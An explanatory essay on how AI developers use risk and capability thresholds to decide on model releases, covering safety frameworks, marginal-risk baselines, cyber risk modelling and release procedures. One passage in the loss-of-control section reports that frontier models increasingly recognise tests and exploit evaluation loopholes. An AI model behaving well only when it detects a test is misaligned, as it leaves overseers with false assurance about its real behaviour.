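# Direct and indirect use of risk thresholds in AI deployment decisions

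## What risk thresholds and capability thresholds are

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be before an activity counts as too dangerous. Regulators use such limits in aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight, and since 2023 AI companies and governments have tried to apply them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them. A developer can use a risk threshold directly, by estimating a finished model's risk and comparing the estimate with the threshold when deciding whether to release the model. It can also use the threshold indirectly, by working out beforehand which abilities would push a model over the limit, writing those abilities down as capability thresholds, and testing each new model for them.

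Suppose a company has trained a model and wants to sell access to it, but worries that a customer could use it to make a pathogen. The company has already decided that no release may add more than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people (an arbitrary figure, for illustration). One way to decide whether to release the model is to check whether it would add more risk than that limit allows. To do this, staff need to estimate how many people would attempt such an attack, how much the model would help them, how often the company's safeguards would stop them, and how many people a successful attack would kill.

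A capability threshold is an ability that a company has decided would be too dangerous for a model to have, such as being able to guide someone with one undergraduate biology course through the production of a known pathogen. Staff can test whether a model has that ability. The company still has to guess about attackers and casualties, but it does so earlier, when it decides to set the limit at this ability and not a lesser one.

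### Risk, capability and compute

Risk here means the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity, as in the EU's AI Act and the main American risk-management standard for AI, so a risk threshold has to specify both. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes risk thresholds as explicit limits on the estimated risk from deploying a model, typically a probability plus an amount of harm such as deaths or economic damage. The equivalent in aviation is a probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

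A statement of severity alone is only part of a risk threshold, which also needs a probability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the company's first published policy on severe risks, was concerned with catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by an AI model and impossible without it. This description specifies the severity of the harm but not how probable it would have to be for Anthropic to hold a model back.

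A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Safeguards are any measures that lower risk, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Developers check whether a model has reached the threshold by running model evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do.

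People use the term "capability threshold" in slightly different ways. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024 and defined a capability threshold for them as an ability paired with adequate safeguards. They warned that others use the term for the ability alone and treat the safeguards as the response to crossing it. They used a separate term, "red line", for an ability so dangerous that no safeguard would make it acceptable. If testing shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold, its developer may still release it to customers with strong enough safeguards, but may not release a model that has crossed a red line.

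A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, usually counted in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), above which a model receives closer scrutiny. The EU's AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup> operations to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A 2023 US executive order, now defunct, used 10<sup>26</sup>.

Training compute is a less direct measure of risk than capability is. More compute tends to produce more capable models, and those capabilities can cause harm in the wrong hands or the wrong setting, but each link is imperfect. A developer can count compute exactly and forecast it before training begins, but the count is weak evidence of whether anyone will get hurt. One respondent to a public consultation that Schuett and colleagues ran alongside their survey called compute "a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy for risks". Efficient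 training methods can give a dangerous capability to a small model that falls below a compute threshold, and a large model above the threshold may turn out to be harmless.

Capability is more closely tied to harm, but it is still a property of the model. How much damage a capability does also depends on who can reach the model, what else they need, and what defences the rest of the world has. The Frontier Model Forum argues against relying on capability thresholds alone because they can miss how people will actually use a system after release. A risk estimate accounts for all of these factors, but it is by far the hardest of the three to produce with any confidence.

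### What each threshold is for

Risk thresholds and capability thresholds are both criteria for accepting risk. A developer can use either to decide whether the danger is tolerable, perhaps on condition of further safeguards. A compute threshold only selects models for a closer look, so whether a model exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations does not determine whether it is safe or acceptable.

The surveyed experts mostly agreed that nobody should use compute alone to determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk, giving the statement an average of 1.20 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They agreed less strongly with using compute to identify systems for further scrutiny, which averaged 0.68. Private-sector respondents, whose businesses this use would affect, averaged −0.17, while everyone else averaged 0.79.

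A capability threshold is a criterion for accepting risk, even though it mentions no probability. A developer that writes "no release if the model can do X" has judged, whether from an explicit limit or a hunch, that X brings too much risk. In its 2023 policy, for example, Anthropic sorted models into AI safety levels, each with its own required safeguards. It noted in a footnote that a model at level 3 might later drop to level 2 if society's defences against biological or cyber attack improved. The model would have the same capabilities but pose less risk, which shows that the capability level was a proxy for risk.

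(Anthropic added one exception. The spread of dangerous information could also lower a model's level, but not if the source was other companies' language models, since that would let every developer excuse itself by pointing at the others.)

### A naming problem

The labels in published documents do not reliably match these definitions. The best-known case is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI called these grades "risk levels" and referred to thresholds for "medium" through "critical" risk, so a reader who started with this document would reasonably conclude that OpenAI had adopted risk thresholds.

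OpenAI's risk grades were capability thresholds, because they were defined by what a model could do. A model counted as "high" in cybersecurity if, equipped with tools, it could find valuable exploits against well-defended targets and build working demonstrations of them without human help. It counted as "medium" on biological and similar threats if it gave people who were already experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat. None of the definitions contained a probability of attack. OpenAI printed a rationale beside each one, and some of these mentioned scale (millions of deaths, for a "critical" biological capability), but the grade itself depended on the model's abilities. Even the "post-mitigation risk" on which releases depended was a capability score, since OpenAI planned to measure it by running the same evaluations on a version of the model with safeguards as on the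 version without them.

Governments have used the terms just as loosely. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* says that 27 nations agreed in May 2024 to develop shared "risk thresholds" for frontier AI, which would include agreeing when model capabilities could pose severe risks without appropriate safeguards. This describes capability thresholds, or at best both kinds of threshold.

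The safest way to tell a risk threshold from a capability threshold is to check whether it gives the likelihood of a harm, whatever its label. A percentage alone is not enough. One of Anthropic's 2023 triggers for level 3 was a 50% success rate on a list of tasks that tested early signs of a model's ability to replicate itself. The 50% measures the share of tasks completed, not the chance that a self-replicating model would hurt anybody. Anthropic's other trigger was that access to the model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. This trigger refers to risk but doesn't quantify it, which leaves the reader to decide how large an increase is substantial.

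### Where the two approaches came from

Developers adopted capability thresholds first. Anthropic credits the idea of a responsible scaling policy to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluations team later became METR. Such a policy is a published commitment to match safeguards to growing capabilities. Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023 and was the first from a major AI company. The British government was meanwhile pressing developers to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted on 1 and 2 November, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. OpenAI's framework followed on 18 December.

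At the next summit, in Seoul, 16 companies turned the practice into a pledge. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they assess severe risks and decide what to do about them. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai; the Montreal AI Ethics Institute later counted 20 signatories. Each company was to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how it had chosen them, and check whether its models had breached them. It would not develop or deploy a model at all unless it judged that the residual risk, the risk left over once safeguards are in place, would stay below the thresholds.

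The commitments left open what a threshold should consist of. A closing note allows companies to define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment context or other relevant factors, so long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. This flexibility was probably necessary to get so many signatures, but it means that the central promise differs between signatories. A company with a risk threshold can compare residual risk directly with its limit. Because an ability and a residual risk are different quantities, a company with only capability thresholds has to argue instead that its safeguards are good enough for the ability in question, and the promise then depends on what it counts as good enough.

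A month later Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung published *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), which set out the distinction between direct and indirect use for this field. They recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They considered estimates of risk from AI too unreliable to be the main basis for decisions, but argued that risk thresholds should play a more direct part as the estimates improve.

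Developers have followed the recommendation only in part. Capability thresholds have become the most common type in their safety frameworks, as the Frontier Model Forum observed in February 2025. But a capability threshold is an indirect use of a risk threshold only if it is based on one. A company that forbids a dangerous-sounding capability without saying how much risk it would accept has skipped the recommendation's first step. That step requires both a value judgement and a technical one, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) listed the acceptable balance of risks and benefits among the questions its members were still working out.

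### Informing a decision and determining it

Whether to use a risk threshold directly or indirectly is a separate choice from how much authority to give the result. People often confuse the two by assuming that anyone who compares a risk estimate with a limit must act on the result. A threshold informs a decision if the people in charge weigh the result along with other considerations and may still decide either way, and it determines the decision if a rule fixed in advance requires them to follow the result. Both direct and indirect use can inform or determine a decision.

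| | The threshold informs the decision | The threshold determines the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct use** | The developer compares its risk estimate with the limit. An estimate above the limit prompts closer scrutiny, and managers weigh it with other evidence. | The developer compares its risk estimate with the limit. An estimate above the limit blocks the release. |
| **Indirect use** | The developer tests for abilities chosen with the risk limit in mind. A model that has them goes to a review, which may still approve it. | The developer tests for abilities chosen with the risk limit in mind. A model that has them stays unreleased until the prescribed safeguards are in place. |

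OpenAI's 2023 framework had a determining rule, which allowed the company to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards. The rule resembles the bottom right of the table but doesn't quite belong there, because OpenAI had stated no risk limit from which to derive the grades. Under the Seoul pledge, a company will not deploy a model if it cannot keep the model's risks below its thresholds. This rule is also determining, whichever kind of threshold the company has picked.

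Indirect use also raises the question of how binding each threshold is. A risk threshold can determine where a company sets the capability threshold, or it can be one consideration alongside expert opinion and other evidence. The capability threshold can then determine the release decision or only inform it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung use soft wording in both cases. They say risk thresholds should "help" set capability thresholds, and companies should rely "primarily" on capability thresholds when making release decisions. A company could therefore follow their advice exactly and still have no rule that would stop a release by itself.

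The expert survey shows why the two choices need to be kept separate. Respondents agreed fairly strongly (an average of 1.22) that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions, which Schuett and colleagues treat as roughly equivalent to direct use. They agreed less strongly (0.56) with the indirect route, using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. But their support for direct use was for letting risk estimates inform the decision, not determine it. They agreed that if a system exceeds a risk threshold, the company should scrutinise it further before deployment (1.49, among the highest scores in the survey). A strict rule against deploying such a system averaged 0.00, mainly because of the unreliability of risk estimates. That average could reflect either indifference or divided opinion. The survey, which one of the 2024 paper's authors led, is therefore weaker evidence against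 that paper's recommendation than the first two scores suggest on their own.

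## Stating an acceptable level of risk and estimating a model's risk

Whether a developer uses a risk threshold directly or indirectly, it must state the threshold and estimate the model's risk to compare with it. Neither is simple. For example, a threshold of "no more than a 1% risk of a major cyberattack" does not specify what counts as major, or which period, countries and baseline to use, so two careful analysts could apply it to the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

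### What a threshold has to specify

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung reviewed risk limits from aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight, shipping and the handling of hazardous materials to determine what a risk limit for AI would need to include.

A risk threshold has to name either a final harm, such as deaths or money lost, or an event that might lead to one, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. The probability of such an event is usually easier to estimate than that of a final harm, but deciding what probability to accept is harder because someone still has to judge how much damage would follow.

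A threshold should also be stricter if it covers fewer scenarios, because the risks allowed under separate thresholds add up. A company that allows 1 percentage point of added risk each for cyberattacks, biological attacks and chemical attacks has accepted about 3 points in total. When US launch regulators merged three limits of 30 in a million (for debris, toxic release and blast) in 2016, they set the combined limit at 100 in a million, which left the overall level about the same.

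The period a risk limit covers matters for a similar reason. Aviation limits are set per flight-hour and nuclear limits per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI because it matches the business cycle, but note that a biological weapon can take several years to develop, so the harm could fall outside that period. Annual risks also accumulate, so a 1% chance each year comes to almost 10% over a decade. And if a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back, so a 12-month limit covers only the beginning of the risk.

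A limit on AI risk probably has to cover harm anywhere in the world, because AI companies sell their products worldwide and a customer in one country can attack a computer in another. Limits for nuclear plants cover a smaller area because a plant mainly endangers its neighbours. American rules consider people within 1 mile of the plant for the risk to individuals and within 50 miles for the risk to the population.

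A threshold should also count only harm that the model causes. At a minimum, this means harm that would not have happened without the model. Because this test alone would include an enormous number of remote effects, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold could count only the direct results of developing, releasing or using the model. Harm to users and attacks by criminals whom the model helped would count toward such a threshold, but the hardship of workers who lost their jobs to AI would not.

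A risk threshold can apply to total risk or to marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cybercrime, since many attacks would have happened anyway. They want the increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Where AI creates a new danger, such as a system that escapes its developer's control, there is no earlier risk to subtract.

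With all of these settled, a limit on cyber risk might read:

> Releasing the model must not add more than 1 percentage point to the probability that at least one criminal cyberattack causes $1 billion or more in direct damage, anywhere in the world, within 12 months of release, compared with the probability without the model.

The wording is clumsy, but two analysts who disagree about whether a model passes would now be disagreeing about the facts.

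### How the baseline lets total risk grow

A developer still has to choose what "without the model" means. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes several possible baselines: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. Some of these are fixed, while others change as new models come out.

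Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish a pre-AI baseline, which excludes modern AI systems (for example, by assuming 2023-level technology), from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers' safety frameworks did not consistently specify which baseline applied.

Suppose the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack is 2% a year without help from AI models, and four companies each release a model that adds 0.8 percentage points. All four companies limit added risk to 1 percentage point.

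| Release | Total risk afterwards | Added risk, post-AI baseline | Added risk, pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.8% | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| Second | 3.6% | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |
| Third | 4.4% | 0.8 points | 2.4 points |
| Fourth | 5.2% | 0.8 points | 3.2 points |

Every release passes against the post-AI baseline, even though the total risk has more than doubled. The second release already fails against the pre-AI baseline. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, compares this process to boiling a frog, because small increases in risk could add up until somebody releases an unacceptably dangerous technology without ever deciding to.

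A fixed baseline has a drawback too. If ten equally capable models are already on sale, an eleventh may fail a pre-AI test even though withholding it would make hardly anyone safer. The pre-AI figure measures how much risk all AI has added, while the post-AI figure measures how much this release adds. A developer could report both and set a limit on each, but once the field reached the pre-AI limit, every company would have to stop releasing models, including companies that had contributed nothing to the increase. Alaga and Chen make the more modest recommendation that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

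Comparisons with competitors are the most contentious kind. Williams and colleagues found that, by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to them in some form. The reasoning is that if a rival already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, criminals will use that one, so a company that keeps its own safeguards strict does little to improve safety.

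This holds only under certain conditions. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful health advice, become more common as more people use weakly protected models, regardless of what rivals do. Attackers can also combine two models with different strengths. And the company has to know how capable its rival's model is and how well that model's safeguards work, though companies have trouble establishing either for their own models. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

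European transport regulators have a comparative rule that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Because the comparison is with the best systems in service, safety standards can only hold steady or rise. By contrast, a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous model available lets standards fall to the level of the least careful developer.

The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* attacks the concept of marginal risk for justifying unacceptable risks. It argues that with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter disagreed, citing a hypothetical case with three developers who each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 99.2%, and removing one developer lowers it only to 96%. Each developer's marginal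 risk is therefore 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. The commenter was right about the ratio, but the example strengthens the post's complaint, because all three companies could truthfully report a small marginal risk while disaster was almost certain.

Models with published weights raise the same issue. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would scale testing to how a release compares with the best closed models, from light checks for one well below them to the most intensive checks for one that exceeds them. An open model of constant ability would therefore get less scrutiny as closed models improve. The comparison also has to account for the fact that people can remove an open model's safeguards by training it further. The framework also observes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with any baseline.

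Koessler and colleagues also ask whether the baseline should include models that competitors are expected to release soon. If it does, each company can justify reckless behaviour by predicting that the others will be reckless.

### Choosing the level

The limit of 1 point in the example is arbitrary. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries have mostly chosen their levels by looking at risks people already accept, copying existing limits, or weighing costs against benefits.

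The revealed-preference approach bases the acceptable level of risk on the risks people already accept. British safety regulators, for example, reviewed the risks people run in everyday activities like driving. These are a weak guide for AI because drivers choose to drive and benefit from the journey, whereas the victim of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. The American nuclear regulator instead compared the risks of nuclear power with those society accepts from coal, its main competitor for generating electricity. General-purpose AI models have no obvious counterpart for such a comparison.

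Most regulators seem to have simply copied limits from other industries or countries. They have largely converged on a one-in-a-million chance of death per year for the risk to a single person, but their limits for accidents that kill many people vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, in which the acceptable probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million per year to 1 in 100 billion. The looser figure came from British rules on transporting dangerous substances, and the stricter one from Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. An AI company borrowing a limit for mass-casualty events could therefore cite regulators in support of values that differ by a factor of 100,000.

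Cost-benefit analysis is the most systematic method but the least used, with the maritime industry as the main exception. Its regulators used airline revenue to estimate how much benefit aviation produces per death, then applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need such an analysis because its potential benefits are unlike those of any other industry, but they note that revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery, for example.

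In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical of cost-benefit analysis. They consider it a poor fit for decisions where safety is critical and uncertainty is high, because it handles public goods and unquantifiable harms badly. They mention robust decision-making as one alternative, though nobody has shown that it works for frontier AI. Climate planners use this method to test each option against many possible futures and look for options that do tolerably well across them.

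Whichever method a regulator or developer uses, it has to choose between a looser limit, which is more likely to let a dangerous model through, and a stricter one, which is more likely to block a safe and useful model. When risk estimates are unreliable, the usual response is to add a safety margin by setting the limit lower. Koessler and colleagues suggest a larger margin for more serious and less reversible harms.

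Some regulators treat one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total number of deaths. The Dutch nuclear regulator, for example, allows an accident killing 10 × N people to have a probability of at most 10<sup>-5</sup>/N<sup>2</sup> per year, so the limit is a hundred times lower for an accident ten times as deadly. A regulator that cared only about the expected number of deaths would divide by N instead, which would make the limit ten times lower.

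| Deaths in one accident | Dutch limit per year | Limit per year if divided by N instead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |

(Koessler and colleagues call this an exponential decrease, but it follows the square of the number of deaths.)

The argument for such a rule is that a single disaster can overwhelm hospitals and institutions that would cope with the same number of deaths spread over many years. Its critics object that it gives a death more weight when others die in the same event. The choice matters a great deal for AI because the feared events are very large. The earlier pathogen example used a limit of 1 in 100,000 for an attack that kills a thousand people, which is 10,000 times looser than the Dutch formula allows. For an attack that killed a million people, the formula would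 give a limit of 1 in a quadrillion per year. A developer could adopt that limit but couldn't show that any model met it, because the probability is far too small to check.

### How to build a risk estimate

A risk estimate usually comes from a risk model, an explicit account of the steps between an AI model's capabilities and the harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) was one of the first systematic attempts to produce such estimates for AI. It presents nine risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, built by the AI risk management organisation SaferAI with outside cybersecurity researchers.

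The team began by choosing scenarios, since nobody can model every possible attack. They sorted attacks by attacker, target and method, and classified attackers on a five-level scale that runs from hobbyists to top-priority operations by the most capable states. They dropped near-duplicates and unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists sabotaging critical infrastructure, and favoured attacks that were already common and in which they expected AI to make a difference. The final nine scenarios ranged from amateur phishing to state espionage. In two pairs, the scenarios differed only in the size of the target, so the team could see whether AI lets attackers move on to bigger, better-defended victims.

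Next they broke each scenario into factors that someone could estimate separately:

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

To estimate an attack's probability of success, they divided it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access to a network or moving from one machine to another. They included a tactic only if failing at it would defeat the whole attack. An attacker therefore has to succeed at every step, and the probabilities multiply. In an attack with ten steps, raising the chance of success at each step from 80% to 90% raises the chance of completing the attack from about 11% to about 35%. A modest amount of help at each step can therefore more than triple the number of successful attacks. Errors in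 the estimates compound in the same way.

The third task was to set a baseline for a world without useful AI. The team drew on police and government data, security companies' reports and case studies, mostly from the two or three years before criminals began to use AI widely. They had an expert review every value. Because the baseline assumed no useful AI, the resulting figures measured how much risk AI as a whole adds, not how much any one model adds.

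They then had to connect the steps to evaluation results, because a test score does not by itself show how much a criminal would gain. They reviewed two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and kept two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. The team ranked the tasks in each by difficulty and measured a model's ability by the hardest task it could solve. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people into handing over passwords or money), which some of the scenarios depend on. For steps that involve it, the experts had to extrapolate from a model's skill at other tasks.

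The team used expert judgement to link scores to risk. For one scenario, ransomware against a small company, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how likely an attacker was to complete each step with help from a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They also estimated how many attackers there would be, how often they would strike and how much damage they would do. Each expert gave a best guess, a range, and a level of confidence that the true value lay inside the range. They then discussed their disagreements and estimated again, a procedure called a Delphi study. The study took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other scenarios, the team prompted language models to act as experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

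Finally, the team combined the uncertainties by turning each expert's answers into probability distributions and running Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each factor and calculates the total damage. The output is a distribution of possible damage rather than a single figure. The team simulated each expert separately before pooling the results, so disagreements between experts widened the distribution instead of being averaged out.

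### What the SaferAI models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated risk above the baseline. A hypothetical model that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks raised it significantly further. The team found no general rule about whether AI helps weak or strong attackers more. Depending on the scenario, the increase came from more attackers, more attempts, a higher success rate or more damage per attack.

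The experts' estimates were highly uncertain. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, which must fall between 0 and 1. Their estimates of uplift varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so they were least certain for the most capable models, where a developer would most need precision. The experts also differed widely in how confident they were in their own ranges.

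The simulated experts roughly matched the human ones on probabilities, but they often predicted much less uplift when estimating quantities. Their total risk estimates were also lower, and the gap grew as the tasks got harder. They gave narrower ranges too, so a developer that relied on them would get lower and more confident estimates. Because only one scenario was available for comparison, nobody knows whether the human or the simulated experts were closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage. They published the figures so that critics could identify which ones they disputed.

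It is also unclear whether dividing a risk into steps produces a better total than asking experts for the total directly. Narrow questions are easier to answer, and experts are more likely to interpret them the same way. But someone has to decide how to combine the answers. If the experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree with the structure of the risk model, and multiplying their answers hides this. An expert who estimates annual damage directly can account for whatever she thinks is important, including how defenders would react, but nobody else can see which assumption most affected her estimate. Using both methods and investigating any large gap between the totals would be a reasonable check, and SaferAI hopes to try it.

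Estimating risk in separate steps also helps when a company assesses its own product. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving different steps to different assessors, which would make it harder for them to steer the overall estimate towards a convenient result.

SaferAI has since begun applying its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It has not yet checked its cyber estimates against records of real attacks, which would be the most direct test of the method.

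### A worked example

A much smaller, invented example shows how to compare a risk estimate with a limit. Suppose that criminals attempt 20 cyberattacks a year that would each cause at least $1 billion in damage if successful, and that each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. A company has trained a model that would help with half of these attempts, raising their chance of success to 0.4%. No other AI system offers similar help, so the pre-AI and post-AI baselines are the same.

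Without the model, the chance of a successful attack is about 20 × 0.1%, or 2% a year. With it, ten attempts succeed 0.1% of the time and ten succeed 0.4% of the time, which makes about 5%. The added risk is the difference:

20 × 0.5 × (0.4% − 0.1%) = 3 percentage points a year

(Simple multiplication overstates this slightly, because two attacks could succeed in the same year. The exact increase in the chance of at least one success is 2.9 points.)

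The estimated added risk is three times the company's limit of 1 percentage point, set out above. The rule the company has adopted determines what it should do about this.

The company could take the 20 attempts from threat intelligence, the 0.1% from past attacks, and the 0.4% from experts who had seen the model's evaluation results. The assumption that half of the attempts get help is a forecast of how many criminals would use the model and get useful help from it. If the experts thought the assisted success rate could be anywhere from 0.15% to 1%, the added risk would range from 0.5 to 9 percentage points, and the limit would fall inside that range.

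### Why some risks resist estimation

The example assumes that we know how often billion-dollar attacks are attempted and how often they succeed. We have no such records for rarer events. If an event has not happened in 30 years, that record alone can only rule out an annual probability above roughly 10%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out an annual probability above 1 in 100,000 in the same way would take about 300,000 years without the event. Engineers in older industries get around this by testing components, which fail often enough to measure their failure rates, and calculating how those failures combine. AI developers can't do the same with a language model because they don't understand well enough how it works or why it fails.

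Ziosi and colleagues point out that many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports and may reflect public attention more than the likelihood or severity of incidents. Koessler and colleagues note that the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might want to attack and where society is vulnerable.

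Attackers and defenders also adapt. The SaferAI risk models treat the factors as independent and assume that defences stay the same as AI improves, but an attack that becomes easier also becomes more profitable, and more people will try it. In the worked example, if the higher success rate led criminals to make 40 attempts a year instead of 20, with half still getting help, the total risk would rise to about 10% and the added risk to 8 points. If attempts stayed at 20 and defenders used the same AI model to fix their software, cutting the assisted success rate to 0.2%, the added risk would be 1 point. The AI model is the same in both cases, so the company could not learn which to expect by evaluating the model's abilities.

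An estimate also leaves out any scenario that the team did not think of or did not have time to model. Nine kinds of cyberattack are a small part of what people could do with a capable model, and a team that selects scenarios partly because they have been common in the past will tend to miss attacks that only AI makes possible. Other omissions can make the estimate too high, such as leaving out attacks that the model helps defenders prevent. But if the risks a company has listed add up to less than its limit, it still has not shown that the model's total risk is below that limit.

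The risk of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and cannot be stopped, is even harder to estimate. A cyber risk model starts from a population of criminals with known habits and a record of past attacks. Catastrophic loss of control has no such record, and there is no agreed list of steps a system would have to complete to cause it. Evaluations are also less trustworthy. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test provides little evidence about what it would do after release, and experts who relied on the result would underestimate the risk. SaferAI is taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control than it used for cyberattacks.

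## Using the risk threshold directly to decide on a release

Companies in other industries mostly use risk limits directly. If the estimated risk exceeds the limit, they add safeguards and estimate it again. Koessler and colleagues take this loop from ISO 31000, an international standard on risk management.

### The procedure

A developer planning to release a model would go through six steps:

1. Fix the limit, including the period, the baseline and the rule for handling uncertainty, before anyone has estimated the model's risk.
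2. Describe the planned release: who will get access, by what route, and with which safeguards.
3. Estimate the residual risk of that release.
4. Compare the estimate with the limit.
5. If the estimate is too high, strengthen the safeguards or narrow the release, then test the changes and estimate again.
6. Release the model once the estimate is within the limit. If nothing brings it there, hold the model back, or give it only to a group of users for whom the estimate passes.

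A company has to set the risk limit first because, once it has a finished model, it has strong incentives to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. It has to describe the release before estimating the risk because the same model carries different risks in different settings. If it later opens the model to anonymous customers or connects it to new tools, it needs a new estimate.

In the worked example, the model would add 3 percentage points a year to the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack, against a limit of 1 point, so the release fails. Suppose the company then checks the identity of customers who want help with hacking tasks, blocks suspicious requests automatically and bans accounts that keep making them. It hires outside experts to try to get around these measures. From the results, it estimates that the share of criminal attempts getting useful help would fall from 50%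 to 10%:

20 × 0.1 × (0.4% − 0.1%) = 0.6 percentage points a year

The release now passes, provided the safeguards stop four out of five attempts that would otherwise have got help. Safeguards for AI models can fail against many attackers at once, because a criminal who finds a way around them can post it online. The company therefore needs to know how quickly it would notice and fix a bypass, as well as how often a typical attacker fails.

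### One limit or two

With a single limit of 1 point, a company that estimates its risk at 0.99 points can stop working on safety, while one that estimates 1.01 cannot release. Many industries use two limits instead. The British nuclear regulator, for example, considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

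Between the two limits, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The principle comes from a British workplace safety law of 1974, and regulators of nuclear power, spaceflight and shipping have adopted it.

Suppose the company in the example adds a lower limit of 0.1 points. Its estimate of 0.6 is then in the middle band, so it has to consider further safeguards. One would halve the share of attempts that get help, from 10% to 5%, reducing the risk by another 0.3 points. Since each attack does at least $1 billion of damage, this would prevent at least $3 million of expected damage a year. If the safeguard cost $5 million a year, an ordinary cost-benefit test based on that figure would reject it, but the ALARP test would probably require it, because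 $5 million is not grossly more than $3 million. If it cost $300 million a year, the company could refuse.

It is much less clear what the company should do if the safeguard costs $20 million. Critics have called the principle vague and blamed it for excessive caution and for stifling innovation. For AI, much of the burden may fall on legitimate users, such as security staff whose requests the model wrongly refuses. This burden is harder to measure than the developer's spending.

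Exceeding a risk threshold could have milder consequences than a ban on the release. Koessler and colleagues suggest that the company could instead have to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release, or run further in-depth evaluations, perhaps with outside evaluators. These milder consequences make sense while risk estimates are unreliable, because a false alarm would delay the release by a few weeks rather than prevent it.

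A company can also combine the two approaches. In the example, it might send any release above 1 point to the board and forbid any release above 5 points. At the original estimate of 3 points, the release would go to the board, which could approve it, demand the extra safeguards or ask for better evidence. However, if the board approves every release that reaches it, only the upper limit has any effect.

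### Which figure has to pass

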